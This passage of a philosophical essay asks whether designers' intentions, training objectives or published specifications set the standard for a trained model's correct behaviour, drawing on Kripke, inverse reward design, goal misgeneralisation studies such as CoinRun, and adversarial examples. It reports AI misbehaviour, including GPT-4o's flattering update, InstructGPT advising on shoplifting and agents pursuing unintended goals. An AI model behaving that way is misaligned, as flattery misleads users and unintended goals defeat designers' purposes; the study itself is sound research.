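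Every real calculator has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so none gives the right product for every pair of numbers. A calculator's outputs therefore fit both multiplication and a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for any calculator, as with plus and quus. Defining a multiplying machine as one that would give the product if it never malfunctioned doesn't settle which function the calculator computes. A malfunction is a failure to do what a machine is supposed to do, and the question is whether this machine is supposed to multiply.

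Burgess concludes that a machine malfunctions only when *considered as an implementation of* some program, so malfunctioning is not simply a physical property. Physical facts can determine whether the machine departs from a given program, but not which program it should follow. People rarely notice this because designers built ordinary computers with definite intentions about what they should compute. The computers did not, in Kripke's phrase, just fall from the sky. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that relative to an eccentric program, a machine with a stuck gear could be working perfectly, and a gear that turned freely could be the fault.

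Knowing which function a machine computes is different from knowing which function it ought to compute. The slow clock's mechanism determines how fast it runs but not how fast it should run, and a model's weights likewise determine its answers but not what those answers should be. The argument from artefacts needs only this distinction, so it is compatible with an engineer's objection that anyone who opens the machine can find out what it will do with any input. It is also compatible with the claim by Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, that a minor elaboration of the standard account of computing a function is enough to avoid Kripke's criticisms.

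Kripke's reasoning is also a problem for the training standard. Jeff Buechner set out Kripke's case in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. Feser reports that Buechner holds that natural selection can't determine which program a brain runs, because for any candidate there is another with equal survival value. Training has the same limitation, since a model that added and a model that computed quus would have had the same losses if no training example contained a number above 56.

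The designer's purpose seems to be a better source of the standard, since the designer can say that the model is for adding. Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition. But if that question has no answer, nobody's words have a definite meaning, including the words of the people who wrote the training objective.

### Designing without knowing the workings

The designers of a pocket calculator specify its program. Developers also write a program for a trained model, but it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. By the standard of that program, a memory fault that corrupts a weight is a malfunction, but the chess blunder is not. The blunder can count as a failure only if the designers set a standard for something they never programmed, and it is questionable whether they designed the model at all.

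Enni and Assent (2021) argue in *Learning by Design* that models are "not just learned, but also designed, albeit indirectly". They distinguish the machine learner, a program that people write, from the model it produces. People shape the model through eight decisions: its high-level objective, training data, data representation, model type, optimisation objective, learning algorithm, output form and evaluation. Each involves deciding something about what the model should do. Choosing the training data, for instance, means deciding what would be good examples of the desired behaviour. The high-level objective provides the reasons for the other decisions. The optimisation objective is therefore one of eight design decisions, and people can choose it badly.

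Similarly, a plant breeder who wants a seedless grape chooses which vines to cross without knowing what most of their genes do, and a vine whose grapes are full of seeds is still a failure for that breeder. But designers' ignorance of a model's workings does limit the standard their purpose can set. Designers who have no idea how a chess model tracks the pieces can't have intended it to track them in any particular way. If one of its internal states represents a bishop on the wrong square and the model still finds a sound move, it has not failed them, even if that state has malfunctioned by the standard of its training.

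Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software can't fail the way a screwdriver can. One screwdriver may wear out while others of its type still work, but a fault in a program's design affects every copy. If a program doesn't do what its specification requires, its producers made a design error, and the program may be working correctly for a design that nobody intended. By this reasoning, if designers wanted a strong chess player but trained their model on average players' games, they chose the wrong games and the model has not broken down. The designers' purpose still supplies the standard, because without it there would be no design error.

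### Which one people change

A defender of the training standard can object that only the objective, not the designers' wishes, affected the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes one way to decide which has authority, a test from Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science. If people respond to a mismatch between a description and a system by changing the description, it was a model of the system, as a map is a model of a town. If they change the system, the description was a specification, with what Turner calls "correctness jurisdiction" over the system.

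When a network's loss is high, developers change the weights, so the training objective is the standard for judging the weights. When the loss is low but the behaviour is still not what they wanted, they change the objective or the data, so their intentions are the standard for judging the objective. The encyclopedia describes the same order in ordinary software development, where intentions provide the criteria for judging specifications.

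This partly answers the objection about wishes. Developers often train several models, test them for the behaviour they want, and release the one that does best. Their wishes therefore partly determine which model people use, even though those wishes aren't part of the loss.

Turner regards his definition as an idealisation, because people also revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive or physically impossible. Designers of AI models usually change the training objective to fit their purpose, but they sometimes change the purpose instead. A company whose model does poorly at its intended task but well at another may decide to sell it for the other task, much as the makers of a wallpaper cleaner turned it into Play-Doh.

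Maia, a chess system built to predict human moves, is a real case where the objective and the purpose nearly coincide. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who presented it in 2020, trained nine versions on games from the website Lichess. Each version learned from 12 million games between players of similar strength, with ratings from about 1100 for the weakest group to about 1900 for the strongest. The versions chose the same move as the human player roughly 46% to 52% of the time, depending on which version predicted which players. Stockfish, a far stronger engine, did so about 33% to 41% of the time. Judging both programs by strength of play would put Stockfish first, but Maia's designers were not trying to build a strong player.

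The developers explain in their notes on the released code that the versions play better than the people they learned from, because each makes the average move of a player at its level. Individual players make different mistakes, and a program that always picks the most popular move avoids many of them. A beginner who wants an opponent of exactly the advertised strength therefore has reason to complain, even though the model's predictions may meet the training objective as well as possible.

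### The written reward as evidence

If intentions have jurisdiction over the objective, then a system that follows its written reward to the letter may be holding itself to the wrong standard. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this thought into mathematics in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward that designers write down as evidence about the reward they intended. The system starts with some probability for each reward that the designers might have intended and updates it by Bayes' rule:

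P(intended | written, training environment) ∝ P(written | intended, training environment) × P(intended)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To calculate the first factor on the right, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written | intended, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average intended reward the system would earn by following the written reward in that environment. The number β represents how reliably designers choose well. If β is zero, they choose at random, so the written reward is no evidence about the intended one.

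Suppose a robot can cross a garden by a short cut over the lawn or by a longer path. Its designers can write a reward that sends it over the lawn or one that keeps it on the path. If they mainly care about speed, the short cut is worth 3 to them and the path 1. If they mainly care about the lawn, the short cut is worth 0 and the path 2. With β set to 1, the probability that they write the short-cut reward is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%, if they mainly care about speed, and e⁰/(e⁰ + e²), or 12%, if they mainly care about the lawn. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to these two priorities, receiving the short-cut reward should make it 88% confident that its designers mainly care about speed.

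Now suppose the robot goes to work in a place with lava, which the designers never thought about. Since the garden had no lava, the written reward would have produced equally good behaviour there whether lava is harmless or ruinous. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should keep its initial beliefs about it. If it started with a 10% probability that crossing lava would lose 100 points, and crossing would gain 2 points either way, the expected value of crossing is 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8. A robot that took the written reward literally would cross. In simulations with a similar lava world, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that cautious planning based on this kind of uncertainty helped robots avoid such side effects.

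The method assumes one answer to the title question, because it treats the intended reward as the standard and the written reward as evidence of it. It also assumes that a complete intended reward exists, with a value for everything the robot might meet. This is reasonable for lava, because the designers did not want to lose their robot, even though they never thought about lava. It is less reasonable if the robot can save time by frightening a nesting bird, and the designers have no view about birds or would disagree with each other if asked. The formula still assigns probabilities to what they intended, even though there may be no fact about what they intended in that case.

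### When the design itself is bad

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe a system for diagnosing cancer whose fault seems to be that it follows its design. A design flaw leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most ordinary tumours. It works exactly as its design plan prescribes, yet it is plainly worse than a system that recognises them. In a more extreme version of the case, the plan contains a line that makes the system crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour.

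Simion and Kelp explain the fault with a general theory of trustworthiness. They hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil its obligations, which come from its functions. An artefact's *design function* comes from what its designers intended, whether or not the artefact ever works. It may also acquire an *etiological function* from a history of success and positive feedback, as a heart does. Cancer-diagnosis systems continue to exist partly because systems of this type recognise tumours. Recognising tumours is therefore an etiological function of the badly designed system too, and the system malfunctions by that standard. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function, because what matters first for anything with a function is that it reliably fulfils that function.

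The feedback in Simion and Kelp's account keeps a whole type of product in existence, for example because hospitals go on using it. It differs from the training loss, which shapes the weights of a single network. The faulty system would still be faulty even if training had rewarded it for ignoring ordinary tumours. Their theory limits how far the designers' plan determines the standard for correct performance, but it doesn't replace that plan with the training objective.

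The overriding function may still depend on the designers. The first diagnostic system had no predecessors, so it would have had only a design function. If it had been designed to miss ordinary tumours, missing them would not have been a fault. The theory also requires us to know which type a system belongs to. Suppose a hospital orders a system to find only rare tumours, because another system already finds the ordinary ones. The new system could have the same weights as Simion and Kelp's faulty system, but nobody would call it faulty. The obvious difference between the two is what people made them for.

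The designers' purpose also explains the original case more simply than the history of similar products does. The designers presumably wanted to detect cancer, and their plan was a bad way to do it. If their intention takes priority over their plan, the system fails by their own standard. This explanation doesn't work for designers who wanted the system to crash, but if they sold it as a cancer detector, it still fails by the standard they announced to their customers.

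European Union law relies on announced purposes of this sort. Article 3 of the AI Act (2024) defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. It defines the performance of an AI system as its "ability … to achieve its intended purpose". A low loss does not count as performance in this sense, nor does success at something the provider privately hoped for. However, a system can perform well under this definition even if its provider promises little.

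In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi objects to Simion and Kelp's step from functions to obligations. Choi imagines that a bioengineer creates a woman whose mind is set on guiding vehicles, and that she has survived because of this skill. She has no obligation to guide anyone, Choi argues, so it is unclear why a car's navigation system should have one. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that a function obliges an artefact to fulfil it only when the artefact functions normally in normal conditions, so a navigation system that nobody ever installs violates no obligation.

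This reply deals with the uninstalled device, but it does not explain how the device differs from the woman. Choi's example is a good reason to avoid the word "obligation", but it is a weaker objection to the idea that functions set standards of correctness. If the woman agrees to give directions and sends the driver into a river, she has navigated badly, whether or not she owed anyone directions.

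### A recommender that does its job

In Simion and Kelp's case, the designers fail to get a useful product. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises the opposite problem with YouTube's recommender system, which suggests what to watch next. Carter says YouTube optimises the system to keep people watching and so generate advertising revenue. He cites research finding that this contributes to disproportionate recommendations of conspiracy videos. If conspiracy videos keep people watching, the system fulfils its function by recommending them. Simion and Kelp's theory therefore seems to imply that the system could be maximally trustworthy, which Carter calls a non-starter.

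They could avoid this result by counting only *representational* functions, such as correctly identifying tumours or faces. Carter thinks this would exclude too much. Google DeepMind's developers, for instance, optimise AlphaCode to write useful computer programs rather than to represent things accurately. AlphaCode would then fail to be trustworthy for the same reason as the recommender, though the two hardly seem alike in this respect.

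Kelp and Simion accept the implication but say it is less odd than it sounds. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing belief in conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out a killing that the boss orders. Moral rules do apply to the people who use the recommender or could modify it, and its promotion of conspiracy theories gives them a reason to use it cautiously, change it, or perhaps not use it at all.

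Rune Nyrup shares Carter's worry and offers an alternative, which Kelp and Simion also discuss. Nyrup derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that *should* govern the social practices it is part of. Roughly, these are the norms that would best allow the practice to achieve its social function. A diagnostic system's obligations would then come from the norms that medical diagnosis ought to have, whatever its makers intended.

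Kelp and Simion reply that the social function of recommending videos may just be to supply watchable content, in which case the recommender passes this test too. Nyrup has suggested defining social practices more strictly, as patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate in ways that benefit everyone or hold one another appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that running the recommender may not be a social practice under that definition. They also doubt that a machine becomes subject to moral norms by taking over a human role, since many factory machines have done that.

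Kelp and Simion's reply is a strained account of what people mean by "trustworthy", because someone who wonders whether to trust a recommender rarely wants to know how well it will hold their attention. But it is a convincing account of correct performance. A system can succeed at a bad purpose, and a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories is more harmful the better it does what its owners want. Nyrup's proposal is more useful as an account of which purposes designers should adopt.

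The recommender reveals a different weakness in the designers' standard. The company wants to hold viewers' attention, while viewers want to find something worth watching. A viewer who gets three hours of rubbish can reasonably call the recommendations bad, and it would be odd to reply that they were good because the company intended them.

### Purposes the designers never had

Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intended and the purpose a user perceives and experiences. Philosophers of technology disagree about which should come first. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) writes that some base an artefact's function on its designers' intentions and others on its users' practices and goals. Still others appeal to its causal role in a larger system or to its history of selection and use.

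Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine several of these ideas in *Technical Functions* (2010). Their central notion is the *use plan*, a series of actions in which someone uses an artefact to reach a goal. Designers, in their view, mainly develop and communicate use plans. An artefact has a function only relative to such a plan. To ascribe a function to it, a person must believe, and be able to justify believing, that the artefact has a certain capacity and that this capacity helps the plan to succeed. The plan's developers must also have selected the artefact for that capacity and passed the plan on.

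This theory allows new purposes, but not just any purpose. In the chess example, the developers might plan to use the matching model as an opponent, while the coach plans to use it to forecast pupils' mistakes. Once the coach has checked the forecasts and taught the method to colleagues, predicting mistakes is one of the model's functions relative to the coach's plan. A gambler who uses the same model to forecast share prices has no good reason to believe it can do so, and its useless forecasts are therefore the gambler's mistake rather than a fault in the model.

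The theory also lets the coach find fault with the accidental duplicate of a trained model, even though the duplicate has neither designers nor a training history. The drawback is that whether a model performed correctly no longer has a single answer, because different users can have different plans for it.

European legislators accept that users can change an artefact's purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider. It can't defend the system by saying that the original makers intended it for something else.

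A purpose can also stay the same when a model's weights change. Ferrario argues that retraining is part of the nature of AI systems, and he classifies them by the technical capability that people design them to provide, such as predicting individual credit risk. Two systems of the same kind can count as identical despite physical differences if they share a function and criteria of trustworthiness, and meet those criteria to a compatible degree. A bank that retrains its credit model every month can therefore hold each version to the same standard. If training alone set the standard, it could change with every new batch of data, and a model trained on a month of badly recorded loans would be correct to reproduce the errors.

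### Models for almost anything

The designers' standard works best when the designers have a definite task in mind. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. If the purpose of such a model is to be useful for almost anything, knowing whether it achieves that purpose does not tell us whether a particular answer is right.

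Large models also have many designers, who may disagree. One member of a team may want a chatbot to answer questions about drug doses, while another wants it to refer people to a doctor. Developers of ordinary software face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they gather the intentions of customers, users and others through surveys, prototypes and focus groups, and turn them into a structured set. If the chatbot's team never settles the matter, there may be no designers' standard for questions about doses, though there will still be one wherever the team agrees.

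Published behaviour specifications, which describe how a company wants its models to behave, help with both problems. OpenAI has published successive versions of its *Model Spec* since May 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Because each document is the company's official position, it can settle questions on which individual engineers differ. Outsiders can also check a model's answers against it.

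OpenAI's document also ranks the company's own rules above those of businesses that build products on its models, and these above the wishes of users. Within those limits, the model should do what the user asks. The designers' purpose is then largely to serve other people's purposes, so the request mostly determines what counts as success. The blunder is a correct answer if a user asks which move a beginner would play, but a mistake if the user asks for the best move. A general-purpose model can therefore have a definite standard on each occasion, even for tasks its designers never thought of.

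Such a document can provide grounds for faulting behavior that a reward encourages. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. The *Model Spec* already told models not to be sycophantic. If the training reward were the standard, flattery that earned higher ratings would have been an improvement, but OpenAI treated it as a fault.

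Specifications can't remove all uncertainty about what the designers intended, because they contain general terms such as "helpful" and "harm" that two careful readers may apply differently to a case nobody foresaw. Anthropic's constitution mostly explains the company's reasons and leaves much to the model's judgement instead of trying to list every case. Companies also revise these documents, so an answer that meets the standard today could be an error next year even if the weights stay the same. Car brakes can likewise fail a new safety standard without having changed, though a defender of the training standard may find this result absurd for a model.

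The two standards are also somewhat harder to distinguish when developers train on the specification itself. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, so the stated purpose affects the weights more directly than an unstated intention could. But the company warns that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not match the constitution's description in every respect. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Both companies measure their models against the stated purpose, whatever the training reinforced.

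## When the training data fit more than one competence

When GPT-4o became too flattering, a reward signal had conflicted with its makers' stated purpose. A model can also fail when the reward and the purpose agree in every training situation, because training can produce an unwanted competence that earns the same reward in those situations as the intended one.

### Two rules with the same score

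In a hypothetical example, a program steps left or right along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, to reach a coin on one of them. During training, the coin is always on square 5. The table compares two rules the program could learn.

| Situation | Program's square | Coin's square | "Step towards the coin" | "Step right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 5 | Right | Right |
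| Training | 3 | 5 | Right | Right |
| Training | 4 | 5 | Right | Right |
| New | 1 | 3 | Right | Right |
| New | 4 | 2 | Left | Right |

Both rules produce the same steps throughout training, so they receive the same rewards, and no score computed from those rewards can favour one over the other. A million more runs with the coin on square 5 would not change this. Some new situations wouldn't either, because the rules produce different steps only when the coin is to the program's left.

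Researchers have studied this problem under several names. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites two that were current by 2020. Geirhos and colleagues wrote about *shortcut learning*, in which a network bases its predictions on a pattern that works in training but fails elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues wrote about *underspecification*, in which many patterns can explain the training data equally well, so developers may need to supply further information to select the one they want. A pattern is a shortcut only relative to a task that someone wanted done properly, whereas researchers can establish underspecification without deciding which pattern is right.

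*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that if a training environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially different one, training can produce a system that pursues the different goal in new situations. The result does not establish how often this happens.

A model can learn an unintended goal even when its training data fit the intended one better. Shah and colleagues built a small game in which an agent (a system that acts) gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training rewards were enough to distinguish the two goals, since it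 had gained points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that overvalued shields could still do well in short games. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this fault.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game that works much like the corridor. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward. Software generates as many different levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

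Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere reachable. The agents still got past the obstacles and headed for the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing the task, because these agents earn a low reward on the new levels.

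How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to what it has learned. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right and two kinds of rightward jump or drop got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may owe its small advantage to avoiding monsters and lava rather than to having learned to seek coins.

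The agents might have been heading for the end wall rather than following the rule "run to the right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours the rightward rule. However, the system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them, so one training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin.

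So a trained network probably doesn't always have one rule for researchers to discover. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that the competence of such networks is often spread over fragments, each reliable in a limited area, rather than unified by a few general principles. Such a network might run to the right in one kind of level and respond to the coin in another.

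When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the new levels, even though little reward was at stake. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it about 45% of the time when it is out of place, as the random program did, then it loses only roughly 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of the available reward by running right.

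A small share of informative examples is not always enough. In a maze game, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

The competence an agent learns depends on the learning method as well as the data. *CoinRun* describes an alternative method in which the agent trained on the standard levels and then kept learning on the new ones without rewards. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. So two methods can start from the same rewards and produce different competences, as one would expect if those rewards do not determine which competence an agent learns.

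### What counts as a retained capability

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do. They require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but that its behaviour there be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training a model from scratch, though they call this definition provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as already doing the corresponding task well. They don't require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

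Both conditions contain the word "well", so each needs a success condition, but supplying one need not beg the question. Shah and colleagues discuss an agent that had to cross a simulated landscape full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the way. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. We can see, without deciding what the agent was for, that it lost the ability to navigate in the first case and retained it in the second.

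Langosco and colleagues try to make this difference precise. Their test compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing a goal with the path's probability if the agent is a mere device following a fixed policy. In a simple grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square, an agent that reliably headed for the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal. An agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere had a probability of about 7%.

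The test's result depends on which goals are listed as possible. If the list included wandering exactly as the lost agent does, that agent would pass perfectly. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose useful prior probabilities for goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. In practice, researchers check a few goals that seem natural to them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which compares ways of training agents in such games, checks that agents with low scores still do well on levels where the true and substitute goals agree, and that they achieve the substitute goal where the two differ. In one game, an agent uses keys to open chests, and only the chests bring rewards. The substitute goal is hard to define there, so the researchers counted the keys the agent carried. No more than three chests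 were within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent put too much weight on collecting keys.

These checks can establish that the agent is competent at something, but not that it should have been doing something else. For that, both definitions stipulate an intended goal. Shah and colleagues identify this goal with the one that the score measures, because they are concerned with cases in which the designers specified the score correctly. Goal misgeneralisation, as they define it, is therefore a failure by both the designers' purpose and the rule for awarding reward, so it can't help us choose between the two. It does challenge the idea that the rewards a system actually received are enough to fix a standard.

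### Ambiguous training in language models

A prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as a training set. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression contained two unknowns, and each dialogue included questions about their values before the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it produced the question "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns.

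The ten example dialogues fit both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "always ask something first". But the prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. A person who relied on that instruction would call the question about 6 a mistake, but the dialogues alone give no grounds for doing so.

It can be hard to tell whether the training data were ambiguous. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative because nearly all the questions it saw in training were innocent, so informative answers were also harmless. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case, the model learned what its training rewarded,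 and the fault lay in the ratings. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

Language models can also bring associations from earlier training to a task that their instructions define clearly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to open a door and reach its goal, it succeeded every time. Other grids contained objects that looked like goals but had no value for the task, and these systematically influenced the agent's actions. The researchers conjecture that the agent had absorbed the association between keys and progress that is common in games, and did not consistently suppress it in favour of the task in the prompt. If they are right, the agent was drawn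 to useless keys by an expectation that is sensible for games in general but wrong for this one. The experiment does not test this conjecture directly, because the researchers did not vary what the model had learned beforehand.

### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see the coin and the wall, but image classifiers also rely on patterns that mean nothing to us, and it is much less obvious whether this is a mistake. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. In a famous case, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but after a change too faint for people to notice, it answered "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

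*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that such errors occur because classifiers learn patterns that do predict the right label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Many researchers had assumed that the errors came from quirks of the training sample.

They define this precisely for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A *feature* f assigns a number to every image x, with an average of zero across images. The feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. Suppose a faint texture has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. The average is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is useful. If an adversary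 can reverse it in any image without visibly changing the picture, the worst-case average is −1, so the texture is not robust. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To test whether classifiers can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues constructed training sets that look entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way.
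2. For each training image, they chose a new class, either at random or according to a fixed scheme in which each class had its own substitute.
3. They altered the image very slightly until the classifier assigned it to the new class.
4. They gave the altered image the label of the new class.

Under a fixed scheme, for example, every picture of a dog might be labeled "cat" and contain faint patterns that the first classifier associated with cats. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

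| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. A person who learned the fixed scheme's labels by looking at the pictures would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that people can't see.

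Critics questioned what the patterns were. Buckner (2020) reviews the debate in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* and in a shorter published version. Eric Wallace argued that one model's knowledge had leaked into another, because the first classifier had learned from correct labels and then supplied the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge across. Their reply is persuasive for the fixed scheme, where the visible features pointed to the wrong answers. But a calculation by Gabriel Goh suggested that with random labels, a little of the accuracy might come from robust features.

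Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that do not directly exploit predictive features *adversarial bugs*, and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Someone who takes the standard of correctness from training can easily call the classifier's answer to a bug a mistake, because no pattern in the data supports it. It is harder to judge an answer when the classifier follows a pattern that helped it label thousands of photographs correctly.

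### Is the panda a mistake?

For Buckner, the answer depends on what the pattern is and what we want it for. He objects to the debate's assumption that these patterns must be treated either as noise or as real features of the world. They may instead be *artefacts* in the signal-processing sense, meaning systematic effects of the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, contains reliable information about the position of a light source, but it would mislead anyone who took it for an object in the scene.

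Whether something is an artefact depends on the purpose. Photographers usually regard lens flares as defects, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* films. We also can't dismiss a pattern just because people can't perceive it. Some birds see colour differences that most humans can't, and networks may predict how proteins fold by using patterns too complicated for anyone to grasp, which wouldn't make a correct prediction faulty.

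Buckner adds that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts, because someone generated it just to make people and networks disagree. That is convincing for the patches of apparently meaningless texture that some researchers create from scratch, but much less so for the panda. That image began as a photograph of a panda, and altering it imperceptibly didn't turn it into a photograph of a gibbon. If someone asks the classifier what animal was in front of the camera, "gibbon" is the wrong answer, even if the pattern behind it is real.

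Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, consider what entitles us to treat the classifier's output as an answer to that question. They imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink in response to some photographs. It has been trained so that the light blinks for most of the pictures in the pile with stop signs and few of those in the other pile. They argue that we can infer only that the network responds to some structural property, S, which most pictures in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S is probably too complicated for humans to grasp. Two networks trained on the same pictures can respond to different properties, since they may classify new pictures differently.

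Suppose a few pieces of coloured tape on a stop sign keep the light from blinking. This is a misclassification only if the network is a stop-sign detector. If it is an S-detector, its output is correct, because the taped stop sign lacks S.

Cappelen and Dever use the example to argue against treating such a network simply as reliable evidence of stop signs, without asking what its output means. They doubt we are entitled to call it reliable, because training gives us no good reason to expect S to accompany stop signs in new cases. This doubt goes too far for new photographs of the same kind as the training pictures. The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on original images were right about more than 95% of photographs outside their training data, which is a good reason to expect them to be right about similar ones. The doubt is justified for photographs that differ in kind from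 the training pictures, including any that someone has deliberately altered.

On their own view, what a system's output means depends on external factors, such as the system's causal history, and we can't find it by examining the internal computations. As with Kripke's calculator, we couldn't determine whether StopSignDetector's failure to blink was an error by looking inside it.

### Verdicts on new inputs

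The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralisation as a case in which a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data". The data fit the incorrect lesson as well as the correct one, so something other than the data must determine which is correct.

A defender of the training standard could refuse to add anything to what training supplied. None of the rewards that shaped the CoinRun agent concerned a coin in the middle of a level, so on this strict view, running past that coin is neither correct nor mistaken. The same would then hold for most of what models do, because nearly every new input differs somehow from those in training. The defender can reply that the standard covers a new input if it is similar enough to the old ones, but this requires saying which similarities count. The altered panda closely resembles other pandas to us, but it resembles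 gibbons in the patterns that the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people chose the notion of similarity that makes the change count as small.

Another option is to look for the feature that caused training to reinforce the behavior. Running right persisted because it led the agent to the coin, and touching the coin triggered the reward. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin has made a mistake, like the frog that snaps at dirt. The faint pattern in the panda image helped lower the loss during training only because it tended to appear with gibbons, so by the same reasoning, labeling the panda "gibbon" is an error.

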